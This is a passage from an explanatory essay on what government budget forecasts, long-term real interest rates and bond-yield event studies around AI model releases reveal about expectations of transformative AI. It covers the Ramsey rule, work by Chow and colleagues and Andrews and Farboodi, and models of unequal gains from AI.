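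The wage scenario assumes that AI doesn't raise GDP at all, and the budget looks very different if it does. Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner estimate that in their most severe scenario, in which AI permanently displaces workers, US government debt would reach about 126% of GDP by 2056, 49 points lower than in the CBO's projection. Elmendorf stresses that the estimate assumes the government won't spend more to help those workers, an outcome he considers neither likely nor desirable. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US* (2026), Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about 5% of GDP by 2036. But factors such as higher interest rates, longer retirements and support for displaced workers could offset more than half of that.

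### Why plan on modest growth?

Forecasting rules explain part of the gap between what officials say about AI and the numbers in their budgets. The CBO has to assume that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. The OBR has to judge whether the government will meet its fiscal targets, so it needs a single central forecast, which it defines as the median of the possible outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance to growth of 1.8% and a 10% chance to growth of 10%, the average is 2.6%, but the median is still 1.8%. A possible AI boom would not change the central forecast until the forecaster thought it about as likely as not.

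UK ministers can't simply substitute a more optimistic forecast for the one from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). When an MP asked whether the Treasury would request a scenario with faster productivity growth from AI, Reynolds (2025, *Economic Situation*) replied for the government that all such judgments were for the OBR.

Overestimating growth from AI also has different consequences from underestimating it. A government that spends the proceeds of a boom in advance has to raise taxes, cut services or borrow if the boom never comes, while one that gets an unexpected boom can spend the money later. The UK is on course to meet its main fiscal target in 2029–30 by only £15 billion. The OBR estimates that productivity growth half a point below forecast would add about £40 billion to annual borrowing by 2030–31. At that rate, losing the 0.2 points attributed to AI could add up to £16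 billion, so the government could miss its target if this small assumption is wrong.

A budget that assumes slow growth and a constant wage share is protected if growth is weak, but not if AI displaces workers and reduces tax revenue. A government worried about being wrong would prepare for both. Elmendorf and his co-authors argue for policies that work like insurance, adopted before anyone knows how large the disruption will be.

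Official forecasters also rely on other people's opinions. The OBR took its interest rates from market prices in August, its global growth forecast from the International Monetary Fund and its estimate for AI partly from published economic research. If investors and economists are underestimating AI, the OBR probably will too, so its agreement with the market is not fully independent evidence that the market is right.

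These reasons justify a modest central forecast better than they justify a narrow range around it. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, which is fairly wide for one year. The OBR bases its ranges on its past errors, none of which come from an economy with AGI. It also bases its 50-year scenarios on historical periods. In the better one, productivity grows 0.4 percentage points a year faster than in the main projection, and GDP ends up almost 17% higher. In the worse one, productivity grows 1.2 points a year slower, and GDP ends up 35% lower. The rules about central forecasts don't prevent the OBR from adding a scenario with growth of 5% or 10%, so the lack of one is better evidence of underpricing than the 1.5% forecast is.

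We can't tell from any of this when policymakers expect AGI. Two finance ministers could both base their budgets on growth of 1.5% even if one gave AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and the other gave it 1%. The term "AGI" appears in neither the CBO's summary of its outlook nor the executive summary of the OBR's October report. For direct evidence, officials would have to give their own dates or probabilities, ideally in private and with a stated definition.

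## What long-term interest rates imply about AI

Few officials have said when they expect AGI, but investors who lend money for 30 years implicitly take a position on it. Chow and colleagues argued in 2023 that long-term real interest rates reflect a forecast of transformative AI. Investors who expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, would have little reason to save. Borrowers would have to offer them far more than the 3.24% above inflation that the US government was paying in November 2026. The argument works well against the belief that transformative AI is likely within five or ten years. It is much less informative about slower or less likely changes, because other causes could hide their small effect on interest rates.

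### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

Someone who earns $50,000 this year and is sure to earn $500,000 next year has little reason to save. An extra $1,000 would make more difference to them now than when they are ten times as rich, so they would rather borrow. Economists call this preference for spreading spending evenly over time "consumption smoothing." If everyone expects AI to make them rich, more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so interest rates rise until borrowing and lending balance.

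Expected extinction also discourages saving, because nobody will be alive to spend the money. Chow and colleagues describe a person who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year and otherwise expects their income to stay the same. If this person borrows $10 at zero interest, they expect to repay only $5. They would want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100%, when a $10 loan would cost $20 to repay.

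Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because hope of abundance could raise them and fear of extinction could lower them. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, also starts from interest rates and studies how bond yields move when companies release new AI models.

There is some direct evidence that people invest less in their future when they expect a shorter life. After a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these studies are about individuals, and Chow and colleagues found essentially no research on how interest rates respond to a threat to everyone.

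### The Ramsey rule

The Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics, combines both effects:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption over the same period. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, either because they are impatient or because they may not live to see it, so a higher risk of extinction raises ρ. The term σ measures how strongly people prefer even consumption over time, and is unrelated to the σ in Jones and Tonetti's formula for bottlenecks.

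Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Setting σ at 1 assumes "log utility", which means that a 1% rise in consumption adds the same satisfaction however rich people are, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With these values, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, and 30% growth gives 31%. Real rates never went above 5% in the paper's data.

Economists' estimates of σ usually range from about 0.5 to 5. Even at 0.5, growth of 30% would give an interest rate of 16%. So if investors were certain that growth was about to reach 30%, interest rates would be several times today's for any plausible value of σ.

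### When the date is uncertain

Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow, and putting expected growth into the Ramsey rule gives too high a rate for a long-term bond. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the economy grows by 2% or 30% a year for the next 30 years. Expected growth is 16%, so the rule gives a rate of 17%. But after 30 years of 30% growth, people would be about 2,600 times as rich, and a bond payment would be worth almost nothing to them. The bond is valuable to them only if growth is slow, which has a 50% chance, so investors would pay about half as much for it as they would if they were sure of slow growth. Halving the price of a 30-year bond raises its yield only from 3% to 5.4%.

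Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI could arrive in any year. Until it arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year. When it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% and a 15% chance that humanity goes extinct. A bond payment is worth nothing after extinction and very little after several years of 30% growth, so nearly all of a bond's value comes from the chance that transformative AI has not arrived when it pays.

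That makes it possible to estimate the effect on yields without the full model. Let h be the annual arrival probability, meaning the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The chance that it has not arrived after T years is (1−h)^T. If r₀ is the interest rate that investors would accept with no prospect of transformative AI, a bond that pays $1 after T years is worth about

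(1−h)^T / (1+r₀)^T

A bond with a yield of y costs 1/(1+y)^T, so 1+y is about (1+r₀)/(1−h). When h and r₀ are small, this simplifies to

y ≈ r₀ + h

Each percentage point of annual arrival probability therefore adds about one percentage point to the yield. If the probability changes from year to year, using its average over the bond's life gives nearly the same result.

The authors' main example uses Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast, which they simplify to a 2% chance a year before 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. The average is 3.3%, so the 30-year yield should rise by about 3.3 points. The full model gives a rise of 3.1 points, from 2.8% to 5.9%. The approximation works about as well for the other cases they considered:

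| Chance of transformative AI | Average annual arrival probability | Rise in the 30-year real yield in the authors' model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 points |
| About 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.3% | 3.1 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

Bond prices show where the small differences come from. In the model, a promise of $1,000 in 30 years is worth $437 today if there is no prospect of transformative AI. Cotra's forecast gives a 36.5% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then, and 36.5% of $437 is $159. The full model gives $179. The other $20 comes mostly from cases in which AI arrives shortly before the bond pays, when people are not yet too rich to have a use for the money.

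The approximation also explains why the risk of extinction makes little difference to the result. The model's yield rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the chance that transformative AI kills everyone goes from 0% to 100%, because the payment is nearly worthless either way. The risk of economic stagnation matters more. Adding a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053 reduced the effect of Cotra's forecast from 3.1 points to 2.1, because people who fear stagnation value a safe bond highly.

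The approximation fails if AI raises growth only moderately, because people would still value the bond payment after AI arrived. In the same model, if growth rose to 5% instead of 30% and there was no risk of extinction, a steady 3.3% annual chance of AI arriving would add about one percentage point to the 30-year yield instead of three.

### Do interest rates rise with growth in practice?

The evidence that real interest rates follow expected growth is suggestive but weak. In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They found a similar pattern in 39 countries between interest rates and growth when neither was adjusted for inflation, but they gave that result less weight because inflation raises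 both.

These charts contain far fewer independent observations than dots. The US data ran from 1999 to 2022, so only four year-end yields had 20 years of growth after them, and all four periods share the years from 2003 to 2019. Growth in the four countries also tends to move together. Populations aged over the same decades, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates without either affecting the other. The paper acknowledges these problems and includes no formal statistical tests.

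The relationship also predicts oddly high US growth today. A line through the ten-year data predicted US growth of 2.6% a year from a real yield of 1.6%, and British growth of 0.7% from a yield of −0.2%. On December 2, 2026, the US ten-year real yield was 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The same line would predict growth of about 4% a year for the next decade, well above the 2.5% that economists in the Karger survey expected. Something other than growth has probably raised yields, though bond investors could be that much more optimistic than economists.

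Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, offered better evidence. They compared real interest rates with ten-year growth forecasts from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about 0.53 points on average. Halperin's rule of thumb, as Roytburg reports it, is closer to one for one. Errors in the surveys may explain part of the difference, because noisy data usually make a relationship look weaker than it is.

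Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the variation in how interest rates changed. The estimate also excludes cases in which forecasters changed their growth forecast by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to avoid distortions in volatile periods. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small changes, while the jump from 2% to 30% growth is 28 points. If the 0.53 figure held for a change that large, real rates would rise by about 15 points. Doubts about the exact relationship matter much less here than when explaining a change of one or two points.

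It is also unclear how much of the relationship is causal. A financial crisis, for example, can lower growth forecasts and interest rates at the same time. The 2023 paper proposed testing this with announcements of new patents, which might change growth expectations for reasons unrelated to the rest of the economy, but it listed that test as "in progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, says that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates and cites the cross-country data.

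Other researchers have not found that faster growth comes with higher real interest rates. *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) found that, across seven US economic expansions, real rates tended to be lower when growth was faster. In *another look at the long term trend*, Kenneth Rogoff and colleagues found no long-term link between growth and real rates of the kind economics textbooks describe.

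Chow and colleagues argue that studies like these measure real rates badly, because before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers had to guess how much inflation lenders expected. Many assumed that lenders extrapolated from recent inflation. In September 2023 that method would have given expected US inflation of about 3.7%, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so the estimated real rate would have been one percentage point too low. Old bonds also carried a risk that governments would not repay them. And over a few years, interest rates can affect growth, not just respond to it, since central banks slow the economy when they raise rates. These are good objections to the older studies, but inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so economists who rely on them have much less history to study.

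Even if faster growth raises interest rates, other forces can easily move them as much as AI would. In *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, Rachel and Smith tried to explain a long-term fall of 4.5 percentage points in real rates. They concluded that slower growth had played some part, but that changes in people's willingness to save and companies' desire to invest seemed more important. The fall in rates was larger than the 3.1-point rise that Cotra's forecast would produce. If AI had pushed rates up during those years, the effect would have been hard to see.

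### Real yields since 2021

Real yields were very low when the debate began. In the fall of 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%, so buyers agreed to lose purchasing power every year for half a century. US yields are now much higher than they were then. The monthly averages below are from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, and the other figures are for single days.

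| Date | US 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| November 2021 (average) | −0.44% |
| October 2022 (average) | 1.71% |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| October 2023 (average) | 2.48% |
| December 2024 (average) | 2.31% |
| February 2026 (average) | 2.52% |
| March 31, 2026 | 2.75% |
| August 20, 2026 | 3.02% |
| November 19, 2026 | 3.24% |

The August figure comes from Kotok (2026). *The Scott Bessent Trade* calls a 3% real yield on long-term Treasury bonds "a generational rarity". By August, the yield was above the 2.8% that Chow and colleagues' model predicts if there is no prospect of transformative AI. At the end of 2022, it was more than a percentage point below that prediction.

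More than half of the rise since November 2021 happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Chow and colleagues considered whether investors might have started in 2022 to expect AI sooner, but thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and the central bank's response were much more plausible causes.

The rise during 2026 is harder to explain. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the increase in ten-year yields from late February to late September was in the real yield, so higher expected inflation was not the main direct cause. *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High* (Baker, 2026) mentions government deficits and borrowing for data centers, as other analysts do. The war on Iran has increased the US deficit, and investors may expect the Federal Reserve to respond by raising its rates. Baker also thinks investors want extra compensation because US policy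 has become less predictable.

AI has led companies to borrow for data centers, but bond investors can lend to them without expecting anything unusual. When Meta borrows to build a data center, it has to believe the data center will be profitable, but bond buyers only have to believe Meta will repay them.

In a March interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), Halperin said this borrowing had probably raised interest rates already, and gave the example of a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. But he attributed most of the rise in yields since 2021 to the Federal Reserve's efforts to control inflation. By September, the largest technology companies were making capital investments worth about 2% of GDP a year, according to Roytburg.

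### What today's yields rule out

Halperin now draws a narrower conclusion than the 2023 post did. The post said investors did not seem to think transformative AI was particularly likely even 30 to 50 years ahead. In March 2026, with the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, Halperin said the market was ruling out only the most extreme growth within a short time. He said that 5% growth would be "astounding", but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected it.

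The arrival-probability approximation supports the narrower conclusion. The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.6 points between the end of 2022 and November 2026. If AI caused the whole rise, investors would be giving transformative AI a 1.6% chance of arriving each year, or about 39% over 30 years. In August, strategists at ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI. If AI caused the same share of the whole rise since 2022, the 30-year chance would be only about 9%. Measuring the rise from the model's own prediction of 2.8%, instead of from the actual yield in 2022, gives about 12%. Current yields are therefore compatible with a very wide range of beliefs about the next 30 years.

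Long-term interest rates are more informative about the next ten years than about the next 30. A 30-year yield depends mostly on whether transformative AI arrives before the bond matures, and much less on when. Suppose investors saw a 40% chance that it would arrive within ten years and no chance afterwards. In the same model, with no risk of extinction, the 30-year real yield would rise by less than two percentage points and the ten-year yield by about 3.5. Ten-year bonds would then probably yield more than 30-year bonds. On November 19, they yielded 0.36 points less.

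The ten-year real yield rose by about 1.3 percentage points between the end of 2022 and December 2, 2026. If AI caused all of that rise, the model implies roughly a one-in-six chance of transformative AI within ten years. The implied chance is lower if deficits or the Federal Reserve caused part of the rise, and higher if something else was holding yields down.

How much the ten-year yield can rule out depends on how fast the economy would grow after AI arrived. The table shows what a 50% chance of arrival within ten years would add to the yield in the same model, again with no risk of extinction:

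| Growth after AI arrives | Rise in the ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 30% a year | 4.6 points |
| 10% a year | 2.1 points |
| 5% a year | 0.9 points |

If investors saw an even chance of 30% growth within a decade, the real yield should have risen by much more than 1.3 points, unless the usual link between growth and interest rates doesn't hold, as in the model in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). An even chance of 10% growth should also have raised it by more than 1.3 points, but the difference is less than a point, and ordinary changes in saving or government borrowing could have hidden it. An even chance of 5% growth would have raised the yield by less than 1.3 points, so real yields alone cannot show whether investors expect a boom of that size.

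## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

The level of a bond yield depends on deficits, central bank policy, people's willingness to save and investors' views about AI. A change over a few days has fewer possible causes, because the deficit and the average age of the population barely move in that time. If a company releases a surprisingly good model and investors respond by expecting faster growth, long-term yields should rise that week. Other news will also affect yields, but as long as AI companies choose release dates for reasons unrelated to that news, it should push yields up about as often as down, and averaging over many releases will remove most of its effect. Economists call this method an event study.

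An event study measures only changes in belief. Investors who correctly guessed how good a model would be have no reason to trade when it comes out, whether they give transformative AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2040 or a 60% chance. So unchanged yields aren't evidence that investors dismiss AI.

### Thirty releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025) applied this method to US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The paper was previously titled *Pricing Transformative AI*, and they revised it heavily in July 2026. The revised version uses 30 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major update to its main model, from ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, to GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. More than half of the dates are in 2025.

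Event studies of economic news often look at only a day or two. Andrews and Farboodi measure changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, and again with 30 days on each side. They chose long windows partly because news about a model can get out before its release. For example, METR had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

Long windows overlap when releases come close together. November 19, 2025 was one trading day after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, two after xAI released Grok 4.1, five after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and 15 before it released GPT-5.2. Andrews and Farboodi's regression treats the change in yields on such a day as the sum of four effects, one for each release. Using data from several hundred days, it estimates the typical effect of being one day after a release, two days after, and so on. Adding these effects gives the total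 change around a typical release. This works properly only if every release has the same effect, an assumption Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is imperfect.

They also needed to know whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI, so they used forecasts from the website Metaculus. People there forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. The median date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13.

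Yields fell around the 17 releases that brought AGI closer, though they should have risen if investors reasoned as the Ramsey rule implies. Across all 30 releases, yields fell on average by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. A fall of that size would raise the price of a bond that makes a single payment of $1,000 in 30 years from $384 to $396. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the only reason.

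Most of the decline came around the 17 releases that moved the expected date of AGI earlier. In the shorter window, larger shifts toward an earlier date also tended to come with larger falls in yields. The rank correlation was 0.59 for 20-year Treasury bonds, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. In the longer window it was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

### Could the fall be a coincidence?

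The 38-month sample has room for only about 13 separate windows of 61 trading days, so many of the 30 releases share the same market movements. They provide less evidence than 30 separate events would, so Andrews and Farboodi used tests designed for small samples.

The permutation test replaces the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeats the calculation 5,000 times. If random dates seldom produce such a large fall, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test is valid only if release dates are as good as random within each year, and they may not be, because a company might hurry a model out after a rival releases one.

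The time-shift test avoids that problem by keeping the real dates, including any clusters. It slides the history of yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days, so that the releases line up with the wrong days. But it requires yields to have behaved in broadly the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 days of data after the last release, which leaves only 22 of the 30 dates.

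Andrews and Farboodi ran these tests on seven maturities of ordinary Treasury bonds and five of inflation-protected ones. If the 12 tests were unrelated, there would be a 46% chance of at least one passing the usual 5% threshold by luck. Yields tend to move together, so the real chance is lower, but still high enough to need a correction, and the table shows the corrected p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the releases had no effect on yields.

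| Releases | Days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| AGI date moved closer | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| AGI date moved closer | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| AGI date moved away | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| AGI date moved away | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

The result for all releases passes the 5% threshold in only one of four cases, while the result for releases that brought AGI closer passes in three. The correction allows for the number of maturities but not for the two windows, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to allow for the windows too. That gives 0.078 in the permutation test and 0.16 in the time-shift test for all releases, and 0.014 and 0.06 for releases that brought AGI closer. Chance is therefore a fairly unlikely explanation for the fall around releases that brought AGI closer,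 but quite a plausible one for the average over all releases.

The fall in bond yields around good news does not depend on any single release. That includes GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when investors had other reasons to buy government bonds. Yields still fall when two or three releases are left out, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. The fall also remains significant at longer maturities after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news.

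The p-values don't account for the choice of release dates, which involves some judgment. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi dated Grok 1.5 to March 28, 2024 and used the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. In the July 2026 version, they moved Grok 1.5 to May 15 and used the September 2024 preview of o1. Both versions report that yields fell, so these choices probably didn't create the result, though they may have affected how strong it looks.

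### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model to infer how investors' beliefs changed from the fall in yields. In the model, investors could have lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. They could also have lowered their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome, meaning human extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. A mixture of the two could explain the fall as well.

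The second figure fits the approximation that each percentage point of annual arrival probability adds about one percentage point to the yield. The first figure is half as large because Andrews and Farboodi set σ in the Ramsey rule to 2, so yields change by twice as much as growth does.

Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, because people who are unsure of their future income save more. In the model, this effect would be larger for distant years than for near ones, because growth compounds. Andrews and Farboodi found that implied interest rates fell by about the same amount for every year from 11 to 20, so greater uncertainty is probably not the main cause.

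A lower probability of extreme outcomes can't be the whole cause either. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices by the same proportion. But ordinary long-term bonds gained slightly more than inflation-protected ones, perhaps because investors also lowered their inflation forecasts.

The revision at each release is small, and an investor who cuts a growth forecast from 2% to 1.95% need not be thinking about transformative AI. But over 30 releases, the revisions add up to an implausibly large change. Growth forecasts would have fallen by 1.47 points, to about 0.5% for someone who began at 2%. Or the annual probability of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points. Since a probability can't be negative, investors would have had to start near 3% a year in November 2022, unless other news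 raised it between releases. That is almost as high as Cotra's forecast, yet real yields at the time were lower than Chow and colleagues' model predicts with no chance of transformative AI.

The consistent direction is also odd, because investors who forecast well should sometimes find a new model better than expected and sometimes worse, so their revisions should roughly cancel out. Before they analyzed the data, Andrews and Farboodi expected unusually large moves around releases, without any particular direction. In the 2025 version of their paper, they instead found moves of ordinary size that were unusually likely to be downward. If investors were learning a great deal about the long-run future from releases, yields should move more around them than on other dates.

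That version covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 and implied that investors revised the probability of extreme outcomes by 0.208 points per release, about twice the later estimate. Andrews and Farboodi presented the result mainly as a sign that investors had become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extremes. In an October 2025 article, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, they wrote that investors seemed "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth".

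The July 2026 version puts more weight on a conclusion the earlier version also mentioned, that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to it. Andrews and Farboodi now treat the pessimistic reading as one of several, since good news about AI could also lower yields by enriching people who save a lot or by improving the government's finances. It is safer to conclude that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because that doesn't require knowing why yields fell. But small moves in yields are weak evidence that investors are considering growth as high as 30%.

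### The missing rise after bad news

Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that moved the Metaculus date for AGI later, though we would expect them to if yields fall when AGI seems closer. None of the explanations that Andrews and Farboodi consider for falling yields clearly accounts for this.

They suggest that the 13 releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability that AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. A release could therefore disappoint people who expected AGI very soon while making it seem more likely in the long run.

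But the probability had passed 95% by the fall of 2023 and had little room to rise after that. Only two of the 13 releases came before 2024, so the explanation depends almost entirely on those two. A simpler possibility is that Metaculus is a poor guide to what bond investors learned. Its forecasters don't bet money, and their forecasts may respond to anything that happens in the weeks around a release.

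Other market data show little sign that the releases were major news. Treasury trading volumes were normal around both groups of releases. Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 mostly moved as they did around random dates.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases in these studies were of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them or its partners. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The sample has 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. Björkegren measured how the 30-year yield changed between 15 trading days before a release and 15 days after it, relative to its trend:

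| Type of 30-year bond | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | fell 13–18 basis points | rose 11–15 | 27–30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | fell 7–10 | rose 7–9 | 15–18 |

The average effect was close to zero when the sample included both kinds of model. This removes much of the problem with the earlier results, which implied implausibly large total effects. Björkegren calculated that, according to those results, releases in 2023 and 2024 alone had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points.

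It also makes the pattern harder to explain by what investors think AI can do, because open and closed models use similar technology and forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both. Investors may care more about who will benefit. For instance, interest rates could rise if many ordinary companies borrow to build on open models, while a closed model might mainly bring profits to its owner.

But the evidence that yields rise around open releases is weaker than the evidence that they fall around closed ones. In several of Björkegren's checks, the rise was hard to distinguish from the trend. The windows around open and closed releases also overlap. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V2, an open model, a week before OpenAI released GPT-4o, a closed one, so their windows share 26 of 31 trading days. The regression has to divide the yield movements on those days between an effect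 that supposedly raises yields and one that supposedly lowers them.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that brought the AGI date closer and those that pushed it back, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The results may differ partly because Björkegren combined open and closed models. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell mainly around good news, but the result was less statistically significant.

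### Shorter windows and the natural rate

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) look at only three days around each release, from the day before to the day after. They argue that investors with money at stake respond quickly, and that longer windows let in unrelated news. They also use four daily estimates of r-star, the natural rate of interest, instead of the yield itself. These estimates are based on the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after models remove the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds.

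Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in r-star within the windows around 26 releases and found a total fall of 23 to 35 basis points, depending on the estimate, or about one basis point per release. Three of the four declines were significant at the 10% level, and one of these at the 5% level. Over all days, r-star rose by about one percentage point from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025. The changes around AI releases therefore do not explain the rise, and if anything they made it smaller.

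The windows around model releases were unlikely to explain much of the rise in r-star, because they cover 75 of the 1,431 trading days in the study and a good part of the rise came before ChatGPT existed. Investors may also change their minds about AI when they try a model at work months after its release, or when companies report earnings.

Expectations seem to account for only part of the fall in yields. The real yield for a five-year loan starting in five years fell by a total of about 63 basis points within the windows, although that figure is imprecise. The four r-star estimates fell by an average of 28 basis points. Most of the difference would be a fall in the extra return that investors demand on these bonds, which is weak evidence about economic growth.

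*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an April 2026 paper by the economist Hanno Lustig with Kung and Paron, reported a similar pattern around 17 earlier releases. The ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window and by 9 in a 15-day window. Most of the fall therefore came close to the release, when unrelated news had less time to affect yields.

Short windows can miss the effect of news that investors take time to absorb. Nvidia's shares fell sharply a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, and Björkegren notes that commentators blamed the model. Leaks are also a problem for short windows. In Andrews and Farboodi's regression, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain some of that, but two or three weeks is a long time for a leak to affect the whole Treasury market. Something unrelated to AI could also have caused the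 early fall. Andrews and Farboodi are right that leaks before the window opens would make their estimates too small, but that doesn't show that leaks caused the fall inside the window.

The strongest reason for caution may be that a similar fall occurred around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. Christensen and Rudebusch found that r-star estimates fell by an average of 23 basis points in total around those meetings, almost as much as around AI releases, and they can't fully explain that fall either. Evidently, yields can drift down around a chosen set of dates while rising overall, for reasons that even specialists don't fully understand.

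A better test would use new data, because all of these studies chose their dates and methods after the yields were known. None of their samples extends past 2025, so researchers could apply the same companies, windows and maturities that Andrews and Farboodi used to the releases of 2026. They would fix one prediction in advance, that yields should fall around the release of models that bring AGI closer.

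## Why low interest rates need not mean disbelief in AI

Bond yields have tended to fall around the release of AI models that bring AGI closer. In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean investors have lowered their growth forecasts or see less chance of extreme outcomes. But several economists argue that investors could expect AI to succeed and still accept low yields, because some effects of AI push yields down while expected growth pushes them up.

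Yields are low only compared with what fast growth should produce. Long-term yields reached multiyear highs in September, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). If investors saw an even chance of 30% growth within ten years, some other factor would have to be holding the ten-year real yield at least 3.3 percentage points below the level that Chow and colleagues' model implies. For an even chance of 10% growth, a gap of 0.8 points would be enough.

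### Unequal gains

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person whose spending grows as fast as GDP. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, drops that assumption in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. In the paper's model, AI automates most human labor, and the gains go to owners of risky assets such as shares. Workers who live on wages and can't buy those assets expect to become poorer, so they put as much as they can into safe bonds. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Long-term yields fall only slightly, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

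The Ramsey rule gives a similar answer if we apply it only to the people who buy the bonds. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, someone whose spending will grow by 2% a year wants 3% interest, while someone whose spending will shrink by 1% a year will lend at 0%, however fast everyone else is getting richer.

The model also implies that the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%. Shareholders could borrow from workers at almost no interest to buy more shares, but their wealth already depends on risky assets, and borrowing would add to the risk.

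A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had found the opposite in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In that model, AI replaces all human workers, and each household receives AI workers in proportion to the capital it owns on the day they arrive. Labor earns 64% of all income and capital earns 36%. When the AI workers arrive, a household with 1% of the capital goes from receiving 1% of capital's 36% to receiving 1% of all income, nearly three times as much.

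Households therefore compete to own capital. Anyone who lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it, so lenders demand a high rate. If households share the AI timelines of Ajeya Cotra or the Metaculus forecasters, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Yet no household ends up with a larger share, because they all save more.

The main difference between the two models is who can own capital. In the 2025 model everyone can, so people who fear losing their wages are willing to borrow at high interest to buy it. In the 2026 model many workers can't, so the same fear leads them to buy bonds. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Real workers fall between the two models, since many own some shares through a retirement account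 and others have no savings.

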